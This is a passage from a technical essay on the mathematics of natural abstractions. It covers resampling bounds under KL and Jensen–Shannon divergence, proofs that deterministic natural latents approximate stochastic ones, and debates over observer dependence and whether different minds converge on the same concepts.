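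A reader of Lorell's later work on the problem suggested the underlying cause. KL divergence averages the log ratio of two distributions, weighted by the first one's probabilities. In the original system, Λ never shows a particle that is missing from detector 1's record, so this combination has no weight in the average. After one redraw, it occurs for 9% of the particles, and the log ratio there is very large.

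### A KL inequality that does hold

While trying to repair the theorem, Wentworth and Lorell proved a weaker result, with some help from a language model. Let P be the original joint distribution of the parts and the latent. Let Q and S be the distributions we get by redrawing the latent once, from X₁ or from X₂. Let R be the distribution after redrawing it from X₁ and then redrawing the result from X₂. Then

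KL(P ‖ R) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(P ‖ S) = ε₁ + ε₂.

Each divergence here is measured from the original distribution, so the average never uses the new weights that caused the trouble. The proof, in the comments on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, combines two facts:

1. KL(P ‖ R) is exactly the sum of KL(P ‖ S) and KL(S ‖ R).
2. Redrawing the latent in the same way in two joint distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. S and R come from P and Q in this way, so KL(S ‖ R) is at most KL(P ‖ Q).

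Both facts hold at every later redraw, so we can repeat the argument. After k redraws, the KL divergence from the original distribution to the current one is at most kε. The same bound holds for any number of parts and any order of redraws, if ε is the largest all-but-one redundancy error. Approximate redundancy therefore survives in the sense that this divergence grows at most in proportion to the number of redraws.

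The state can lose many bits even when the divergence is small. In the detector example, the divergence after two redraws is 0.27 bits, within the inequality's limit of 0.47 bits, but the state has lost 5.3 bits of information about Λ. The divergence is small because any particle that Λ indicates still has a 90% chance of appearing in both records. The loss in bits is large because the other 10% of cases erase something very improbable.

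With 100 measurements of a stick, the all-but-one error is about 0.007 bits, so the divergence can reach about 0.7 bits after a sweep. This is realistic for the exact length, because a single sweep moves the average by more than the original uncertainty about the length. The rough length lasts for many sweeps.

### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Lorell replaced KL divergence with the *Jensen–Shannon* (JS) divergence. To calculate it, we take the average of two distributions U and V and measure how far each is from that average:

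JS(U ‖ V) = ½ KL(U ‖ (U+V)/2) + ½ KL(V ‖ (U+V)/2).

If we toss a fair coin to choose U or V and draw one sample from the one chosen, JS is the number of bits we learn from the sample about how the coin landed. JS never exceeds one bit, so even an extremely rare event cannot make it large. The square root of JS obeys the triangle inequality.

On 31 October 2025, Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. Suppose that a latent has redundancy errors ε₁ and ε₂ and mediation error ε_med, all now measured in JS. If we redraw it from X₁, the new latent has

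- no redundancy error for part 1,
- a redundancy error of at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² for part 2, and
- a mediation error of at most (2√ε₁ + √ε_med)².

If every original error is at most ε, both limits are 9ε, the same factor as in the failed theorem.

For redundancy, the proof adds three distances. The first is √ε₁, between the original distribution and the once-redrawn one. The second is √ε₂, between the original and the distribution we get by redrawing from X₂ instead. The third is the distance between the original and the once-redrawn distribution after both are redrawn from X₂. It is at most √ε₁, because redrawing cannot move them further apart. The proof of the mediation bound is similar. Lorell tested the bounds numerically on three binary variables and found no violation, though similar searches had also missed the earlier mistake. The proof is better evidence because it uses no small-error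 approximation.

It is less clear whether JS is the right measure. A commenter objected that KL divergence is asymmetric for a reason, since it measures the loss from modelling a true distribution with a false one. Another replied that this makes KL appropriate here, because the theory is about which models agents would prefer for making predictions. Lorell was unsure whether to switch to JS throughout. The detector example shows that switching would give up a guarantee, because a bound on JS does not limit how many bits of information the state loses.

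### How many redraws do the bounds cover?

Lorell's theorem covers one redraw of the latent. Applying it repeatedly would multiply the bound by up to 9 each time, but measuring every distance from the original distribution gives a much tighter bound.

Let P_k be the joint distribution after k alternating redraws. Suppose both original redundancy errors are at most ε in Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. We measure distance by the square root of JS.

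1. Redrawing the latent from either part moves P by at most √ε.
2. Redrawing it in the same way in two distributions cannot increase the distance between them. Each redraw therefore adds at most √ε to the distance from P, so P_k is at most k√ε away.
3. To find the redundancy error of P_k, we compare it with the distribution after one more redraw. We go from P_k back to P, a distance of at most k√ε. Redrawing P moves it by at most √ε. The distance from there to the redrawn P_k is again at most k√ε.

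The total is (2k + 1)√ε, so the JS redundancy error after k redraws is at most

(2k + 1)²ε.

For k = 1, this gives Lorell's factor of 9. A similar argument gives a limit of (3k√ε + √ε_med)² for the mediation error.

If the original errors are small in KL, the KL inequality gives a better result. JS is never more than (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, times the KL divergence. We know that KL(P ‖ P_k) is at most kε, so the distance from P to P_k grows only as √k. The JS redundancy error is then at most

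0.35 (2√k + 1)²ε,

which is about 1.4kε when k is large.

Since JS cannot exceed one bit, a bound of one bit or more gives no information. The table shows how many redraws each formula covers before its bound reaches one bit. The two columns start from different assumptions, with ε a JS error in one and a KL error in the other.

| Original error ε, in bits | Redraws covered, ε in JS | Redraws covered, ε in KL |
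|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 63 |
| 0.0001 | 49 | about 7,100 |
| 0.000001 | 499 | about 720,000 |

In a two-part system, 49 redraws are about 25 sweeps.

Both formulas can underestimate how many redraws the information survives. Suppose someone records a coin flip with a one-in-a-million chance of error, and Λ is the original result. The larger redundancy error is 0.0000015 bits in JS and 0.000021 bits in KL. The JS formula covers 407 redraws and the KL formula about 33,600, but the correlation with the original flip takes about 500,000 redraws to fall to 1/e. The KL formula comes closer because its bound grows in proportion to k, as the chance of a copying error does at first.

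### From noisy latents to deterministic ones

Wentworth and Lorell had needed the 2025 theorem as a step toward proving that whenever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a nearly equally good deterministic one exists too. Each part of the system approximately determines a deterministic latent, whereas a stochastic one can contain randomness that no part determines.

One reader gave the example of a room's temperature, which affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Suppose both change at about the same threshold temperature. Once we know whether the mirror is foggy, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking the person's skin. Either observation shows which side of the threshold the temperature is on, but not its exact value. The side of the threshold is therefore a deterministic latent.

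The result is easy to prove if the stochastic latent is exact. The possible values of the two parts fall into separate blocks, as with the pair of thermometers, and the parts are independent within each block. Any exact latent must identify the block, so we can keep the block label and discard the rest.

For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists":

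1. Redraw the latent from X₂. One redundancy condition now holds exactly, and by the resampling theorem the other errors are at most 9ε.
2. Improve the latent until no error can fall without another rising, while keeping that condition exact.
3. If two values of the improved latent can occur with the same value of X₂, they predict exactly the same distribution for X₁. Merging the two values therefore does not increase any of the errors.
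4. After all such mergers, X₂ determines the latent. Any information about the latent that X₁ lacks is then information that X₂ adds, which the redundancy error already limits.

Wentworth explained in the comments that the merging property holds only when one redundancy condition is exact, not for all optimal latents. The proof therefore depended on the resampling step, and both the proof and the theorem failed.

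This was awkward because Wentworth and Lorell had just rewritten their paper on natural latents around deterministic ones, which give cleaner guarantees. They had earlier worried that requiring deterministic latents would exclude too many real systems, but the proof had seemed to settle that worry.

#### Evidence before a proof

In January 2026, Gillen and Harwood reported strong numerical evidence that the result was true anyway. They scored each latent by the sum of its mediation error and its two redundancy errors. For deterministic latents, the redundancy errors are H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂). For two binary parts, the best deterministic score they found was at most about 1.82 times the best stochastic score. Long searches with three values per part gave a ratio of about 1.79, although their optimiser often got stuck on poor solutions in these larger cases.

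The coin with a record that is wrong 10% of the time comes close to their worst binary case. A constant latent scores 0.531 bits, all the information the coin and the record share. A copy of the coin scores 0.469 bits, the uncertainty about the coin given the record, and no deterministic latent scores lower.

A noisy latent can score lower than the best deterministic one. Suppose Λ is a fresh coin flip whenever the coin and the record disagree, and repeats their shared value with a 4% chance of error when they agree. Its score is 0.269 bits, and the best deterministic score is 1.75 times as high. The ratio reaches 1.82 when the record is wrong about 11% of the time.

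Gillen and Harwood hoped to prove the general result by showing that the stochastic score is always at least some fixed fraction of the best score achieved by a constant or a copy. A commenter's counterexample shows that this approach fails. In it, each part is a string of 2k random bits, and the two strings share their first k bits but are otherwise independent. The shared half is an exact deterministic latent with a score of zero, but a constant and a copy of either string each score k bits.

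#### The proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof, found with the help of language models and checked in the proof language Lean. It shows that for any two parts with finitely many values,

best deterministic score ≤ C × score of any stochastic latent,

where C = 1771 works for every distribution. Another researcher had already formalised the conjecture by hand, and a short addition to Lorell's proof established that version as well.

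Others soon lowered C to 698, 517 and 96, and then to below 7, with proofs checked in Lean. Lower bounds rose to 1.948 and 1.96, and then a computer proof using an explicit distribution on 30 points arranged in a circle showed that C must be greater than 2. The best possible constant therefore lies between 2 and 7, higher than the value of about 1.84 that Lorell had expected from his own tests. A factor of 2 is enough for binary variables, so the small cases that Gillen and Harwood tested were slightly easier than the general one.

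The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. One participant wanted a stronger version, in which the deterministic latent would have no more mediation error than the stochastic one, and its redundancy errors would be at most a fixed multiple of the stochastic one's. The coin and its unreliable record are a counterexample. Suppose a stochastic latent reveals the coin with probability 1% and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits, slightly below the 0.531 bits of a constant latent, and its redundancy errors total 0.0047 bits. Any deterministic latent with a mediation error that low must vary with the coin or the record, so its redundancy errors total at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times as much. This ratio grows without limit as the probability of revealing the coin approaches zero. Allowing slightly more mediation error removes this counterexample, because a constant latent then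 qualifies.

Another Lean proof covers any number of parts, with a constant that depends on how many there are. It applies to any-one redundancy, all-but-one redundancy and the conditions in between.

Lorell published his original proof only as Lean code, so it is unclear whether the proof redraws the latent at any point. A description of the version with C = 698 lists other tools, including the *maximal correlation*, which is the largest correlation between any function of X₁ and any function of X₂. This is also the factor that limits how much correlation can survive each redraw when we alternate between two parts, so the proof and resampling share some mathematics.

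The new theorem does not restore the old resampling theorem. In the detector example, Λ is already a deterministic latent with a total error of only 0.47 bits, but the second redraw still loses 4.9 bits.

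## What does the argument show about natural abstraction?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that a well-defined summary of a system's redundant information exists, that this summary is small compared with the system, and that different minds settle on roughly the same one. A proof that some information survives resampling is not enough to establish all three claims, and the mathematics supports them to very different degrees.

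When Wentworth presented the resampling argument in 2022, he wrote that part of the hypothesis was "now basically proven", namely that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system. This depended on the proofs holding up and their loopholes being harmless, and he limited the claim to worlds with local laws. He also noted that the theorems did not yet deal with numerical approximation, uncertainty about logical facts, or the dimension of the summary.

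*Natural Abstractions* objects that a claim about low dimension can't be called basically proven if the theorems don't address dimension. Wentworth replied that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had claimed too much.

The best-supported claim is that a summary exists. The summary is the component label in a finite system, and the tail information in an infinite system that meets Stroock's conditions. Neither result depends on the steps that failed in Wentworth's own proofs.

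### How small is the summary?

These results don't limit the summary's size, as Leon Lang complained in 2022. The 2023 review accepts that our universe has good low-dimensional summaries at large distances. But some mathematical structures clearly don't, so this is a claim about our universe that needs empirical evidence. The reviewers advise readers to base their opinion on examples and experiments rather than on the theorems.

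Nate Soares, who had earlier pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found another gap in the argument. Wentworth hoped that if only a little information connects distant parts, the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem would give a simple formula for the distribution. Soares pointed out that the theorem instead requires a short summary of the *observations* that keeps everything they reveal about the connecting information. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and that he had kept confusing the two requirements.

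The stick of unknown length shows the difference. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, the average of the measurements contains all their information about the length. If the errors instead follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values, the length is still one number, but no exact summary is shorter than the sorted list of measurements. The median is a short approximate summary, and with many measurements it loses only about 0.15 bits of information about the length. This suggests that a useful theorem about size would have to allow small errors.

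Even a small summary might not correspond to separate concepts. A gear's rotation speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is the speed multiplied by the square of the temperature. The resampling argument identifies the redundant information only as a whole, and does not explain why people divide it into speed and temperature. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) describes a partial remedy, looking for components of the summary that are natural latents of different chunks of the system. In an electronic circuit, this might separate the individual wires and transistors.

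### Whose probabilities?

Lang also objected that the surviving information seems to depend on the observer, because resampling draws new values from somebody's probability distribution.

Suppose we divide a container of gas in equilibrium into chunks of a million atoms each, and a visitor thinks that any temperature from 0 to 50 °C is equally likely. The velocities of the atoms in one chunk determine the temperature to within about a quarter of a degree. So for the visitor, one chunk contains about 5.6 bits of information about the temperature, and two chunks share about 5.1 bits. If we redraw one chunk using the visitor's probabilities, the new atoms' speeds fit the temperature of the other chunks.

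An engineer has set the temperature to exactly 20 °C. In the engineer's model, the chunks are independent because the only thing they had in common, the temperature, is already known. One sweep therefore erases everything about the starting state. The gas is the same in both cases, but the engineer's resampling has no temperature information to conserve. This is why Wentworth and Lorell begin their gas example with an observer who is uncertain about the temperature.

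The engineer still seems to use the concept of temperature, since it appears as a fixed number in the engineer's formulas. But resampling can't find the concept there, because it detects only what a model is uncertain about.

Wentworth's "God's eye" model avoids the disagreement by using a single distribution for everyone, but this leaves open where the probabilities come from. He later suggested to the three reviewers that they could come from the shortest computer program that outputs the exact state of the whole universe. The latents are that program's internal variables. Temperature would presumably count as a latent whether or not anybody knows it, because a program that stores it can describe the atoms' velocities more briefly. Several programs of nearly the same length might give a variable slightly different values, so some uncertainty would remain. No algorithm can find the shortest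 program in general, so the suggestion defines the latents without providing a method for finding them.

#### Two models that differ by 50 bits

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that two observers can disagree badly even when their distributions are approximately the same. Its example is a channel that transmits a million random bits. The channel is either perfect, so the output equals the input, or broken, so the output is random and independent of the input. Alice gives the broken channel a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, and Bob gives the perfect channel a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

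The KL divergence between Alice's and Bob's distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits of the message. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty. Each latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit under the corresponding distribution.

Alice's and Bob's models disagree in the same way under long-run resampling. In Alice's model, a redrawn input almost certainly copies the output, so the message lasts for about 2⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵) redraws. In Bob's model, the message is almost certainly lost once both parts have been redrawn.

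It is debatable whether this is a fault. One reader compared it to a short paper that settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. Such a paper contains few bits but ought to change which concepts researchers use. Another reader thought a realistic agent would keep a separate latent for each hypothesis, along with the probability that the hypothesis is correct. Alice and Bob would then have the same two latents and disagree only about the probabilities.

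The latent X′, made by redrawing every part once, partly solves the problem. Alice's and Bob's versions of X′ still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal. But if Alice and Bob are given the same value of X′, their predictions about the channel differ by only about 100 bits on average. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound of this kind, but it weakens as the number of parts grows, and they consider it mediocre. Another option is to assume that the environment has one true distribution, which both agents try to approximate.

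#### Whose parts?

The division into parts can also depend on the observer. Lang and Jenner noted that in the pencil example, each part is already a whole pencil, so the model includes the concept before any resampling starts. Soares had the same worry about defining a window by what other windows reveal about it. Wentworth and Lorell have since used the natural latent conditions to justify grouping things into particular clusters, which might remove some of the circularity.

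C. Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research who works on quantum decoherence, pointed out in a comment on the 2023 review that the same problem arises in quantum mechanics. Riedel and other researchers in that field want to define the "branches" of a quantum state by the facts recorded in many separate regions. They take the regions from the layout of space. The branches should stay the same however one describes the contents of each region, but they may change if a description mixes distant regions together. This is close to Wentworth's reply that the local structure of the universe favours certain patches.

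### Conserved in time or conserved under resampling?

Riedel's comment also made the more basic point that physicists describe a fluid by variables such as its density, momentum and temperature because the underlying quantities are locally conserved over time, not just under resampling. These variables are useful in practice mainly because they can be predicted from one another. The equations for a fluid's large-scale flow need no information about individual molecules, whereas most other sets of variables depend on details they leave out. One of the reviewers replied that Wentworth seemed to be deliberately aiming for something other than predictability.

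Information can last over time without surviving resampling, and it can survive resampling without lasting over time. A defect in one patch of a crystal may last for centuries, but if no other part of the crystal contains information about it, redrawing that patch once erases it. A room's temperature is redundant across the air at any moment, so it survives resampling even if someone is about to open a window and change it.

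Suppose a model of an isolated gas fixes the total kinetic energy of the atoms exactly. If we redraw one atom's velocity given all the others, its kinetic energy must stay the same, so it gets a new direction but keeps its old speed. Resampling one atom at a time therefore preserves every atom's speed forever, although real collisions would scramble the speeds almost at once. Redrawing two atoms' velocities together fixes this, because the atoms can divide their combined energy differently, much as they would in a collision.

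Wentworth's own explanation of why temperature is a natural abstraction now relies on how a system changes over time. *The Plan − 2025 Update* returns to his example of a sealed box of gas, where chaotic collisions soon leave only the conserved quantities useful for prediction. Soares described the same idea as a plateau, where someone who knows these quantities can predict a molecule's later velocity as well as any superintelligence could, unless it simulated the entire gas from almost perfect initial data.

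Soares also saw how the two notions might connect. The standard formula for the state of a small piece of gas needs only an average energy, which one can infer from the surroundings. Physical conservation and equilibrium together are one reason the surroundings contain this information.

#### A record that survives chaos

Cao and Nussinov (2026), in *Redundancy from Subsystem Thermalization*, tested this connection in a quantum system. A qubit, a system with two basic states, first interacts with every qubit in a large environment, leaving a partial record of its state in each one. The interaction then stops, and the environment evolves chaotically by itself. Cao and Nussinov measured how much information a portion of the environment contained about the original qubit.

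The result depended on whether the records of the two states had the same energy per environment qubit. When they did, the chaotic evolution left almost no information in any portion smaller than half of the environment, though larger portions still had it. When the energies differed, even a modest portion continued to reveal about one bit. If the direction of the initial interaction is random, the energies differ with probability one, so Cao and Nussinov regard the case in which the information persists as typical.

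Chaos spreads the energy evenly but cannot destroy it, so any sizeable portion of the environment is enough to tell which of the two energy densities the environment has. A portion's shortfall from the full bit shrinks at least exponentially with the portion's size, so the number of nearly complete copies grows in proportion to the environment. If the two energy densities differ by a small amount δ, telling them apart takes a portion of roughly 1/δ² qubits. The proof assumes that the energy of a large portion fluctuates in the same way as the energy of the whole.

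In both versions, the whole environment retains the information because quantum evolution is reversible. Only the change in a conserved quantity's density makes the information redundant. Without that change, the information is present but can't be read from small regions, like the message in a parity code.

This supports Wentworth's intuition that the lasting information in a chaotic system is also the redundant information, but under special conditions. The initial interaction has to connect one qubit directly to a large part of its environment, which Cao and Nussinov call a "radical ingredient". There is also less redundancy if every pair of environment qubits interacts, because the number of copies then grows only as the square root of the environment's size.

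### From long runs to natural latents

Wentworth's 2022 theorem applied only to infinite systems. Soares thought this was fatal, because there are only finitely many windows, and a theorem without a useful finite version could not explain the concept of a window. Wentworth told the three reviewers that finite approximations were clearly the right approach and that he was already working on them.

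He first turned to *minimal latents*. A minimal latent makes all the parts independent of one another, and contains nothing that some other latent with this property lacks. An informal argument connects it to resampling:

1. Once we know all the parts but one, the parts have nothing further to tell us about each other. Any n − 1 parts together therefore count as a latent that makes the parts independent.
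2. The minimal latent contains no information that these n − 1 parts lack.
3. This is true whichever part we leave out, so redrawing a single part cannot erase anything the minimal latent reveals.

Natural latents replaced the resampling approach in 2023 with separate conditions for mediation and redundancy. Each condition has an error measured in bits, so one can check a candidate latent in a finite system without choosing a number of resampling steps.

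But it is unclear which kind of redundancy everyday concepts have. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2024 account imagined dividing an animal into tiny cubes and listing the atoms in each. You could infer a lot about the cubes together from knowing that the animal is a dog, but you could rarely tell from a single cube whether the animal was a dog or a cat, unless the cube happened to contain DNA. The account's definition requires only all-but-one redundancy. The concept of a dog easily meets this requirement if the parts are many different dogs, because no single dog has much effect on what dogs are like in general. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* argues that any-one redundancy across two or three large chunks is enough for comparing two agents' latents.

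Long-run resampling is a special case of the newer framework. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider a Markov chain that, over some period, keeps one component of its state almost unchanged and loses almost all information about the rest. This component is an approximate natural latent of the first and last states, because it can be read from either one and they are almost independent given its value. The steps can be moments in physical time or redraws in a model. A magnet's sign qualifies during the long period when resampling has erased everything else. The message in a parity code also qualifies, because each complete state counts as one part, no matter how many places within it hold the information.

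### Would two minds agree?

The 2025 paper makes the claim about different minds precise. Alice and Bob both divide the world into the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them, but their models can contain entirely different latents. Each agent's latent only has to satisfy mediation, which means that it explains everything the two observations have in common.

Under these assumptions, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural. In the exact case, the proof that a natural latent is sufficient is short:

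1. If Alice's latent is natural, X₁ alone determines it, and so does X₂.
2. Once we know Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
3. Alice's latent must then be independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value. Bob's latent therefore determines it.

Naturalness is also necessary. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, so it must be redundant.

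The theorem also allows for errors. Given one agent's latent, the uncertainty about a redundant quantity is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_red now measures how uncertain the quantity is given a single observation. Suppose Alice flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which face is more common in the first batch. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about her result on average. If Bob's latent is the bias, it therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about her result.

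A similar argument covers everything that resampling conserves exactly in a finite system with any number of parts. Suppose the parts are independent given a latent. Once we know the latent's value, any values the parts can still take individually, they can also take together. We can therefore get from any remaining state to any other by changing one part at a time, so all the remaining states lie in the same component. This means the latent determines the component label. If a mind has a latent that explains all the dependence between the parts, that latent therefore contains the information that survives resampling.

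This is the strongest mathematical support for the claim that minds agree, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. The visitor and the engineer make different predictions about the gas, so the theorem does not apply to them. The noisy channel example shows that even a small KL divergence between two agents' predictions isn't enough.

The guarantee also covers only what information a latent contains. *Natural Abstractions* points out that a code can contain a full message and still be practically impossible to decipher. Similarly, Bob's latent could determine Alice's without anyone being able to work out the translation. Wentworth agreed with this criticism, and his 2025 update still lists how minds represent abstractions as an open problem.

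The theorem also doesn't prove that minds will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, which should suit a mind that can pass only limited information from its observations to its predictions. It is also the largest latent that satisfies redundancy, which should suit a mind that needs conclusions that don't rest on any single observation.

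### What has anyone tested?

Wentworth has always described the hypothesis as mainly empirical. In 2021 he said repeatedly that he expected to run experiments soon, but the 2023 review found no major ones. He replied that in 2022 he had done some fairly simple checks on neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Those checks concerned information at a distance, not redundancy.

One obstacle is computation, because a full table of the joint distribution of many patches of wood grows exponentially with the number of patches. Wentworth estimated in 2022 that his theorems would reduce the work to roughly the cube of the model's size, which was still too slow for the large models where he expected interesting results. Nobody appears to have published a test of long-run resampling on data from a real system. Mathematicians' analyses of magnets and other models show how the surviving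 information behaves, but in most of these models physicists already knew which summary to look for.

As further evidence that minds converge, Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise, and that researchers can often combine parts of separately trained networks. But these observations would also be true if minds converged for a reason unrelated to redundancy. For example, one critic attributes the similarity between networks to their shared training on human photographs, text and code.

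Soares liked Wentworth's intuitions but found the technical results only suggestive. He guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit a huge number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would largely determine which ones it used. The later translation theorem partly addresses this, because it shows that a natural latent must be contained in any latent that explains the same observations. It doesn't explain why a mind would model those observations.

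*The Plan − 2025 Update* calls natural latents a major foothold, but reports that Wentworth and Lorell now focus mainly on finding the next one. Resampling is still among the open problems. A natural latent summarises what distant parts have in common, but does not provide a way to sample realistic low-level details for a small region. One would first have to sample a realistic boundary around the region, and they do not yet know how to do that efficiently.
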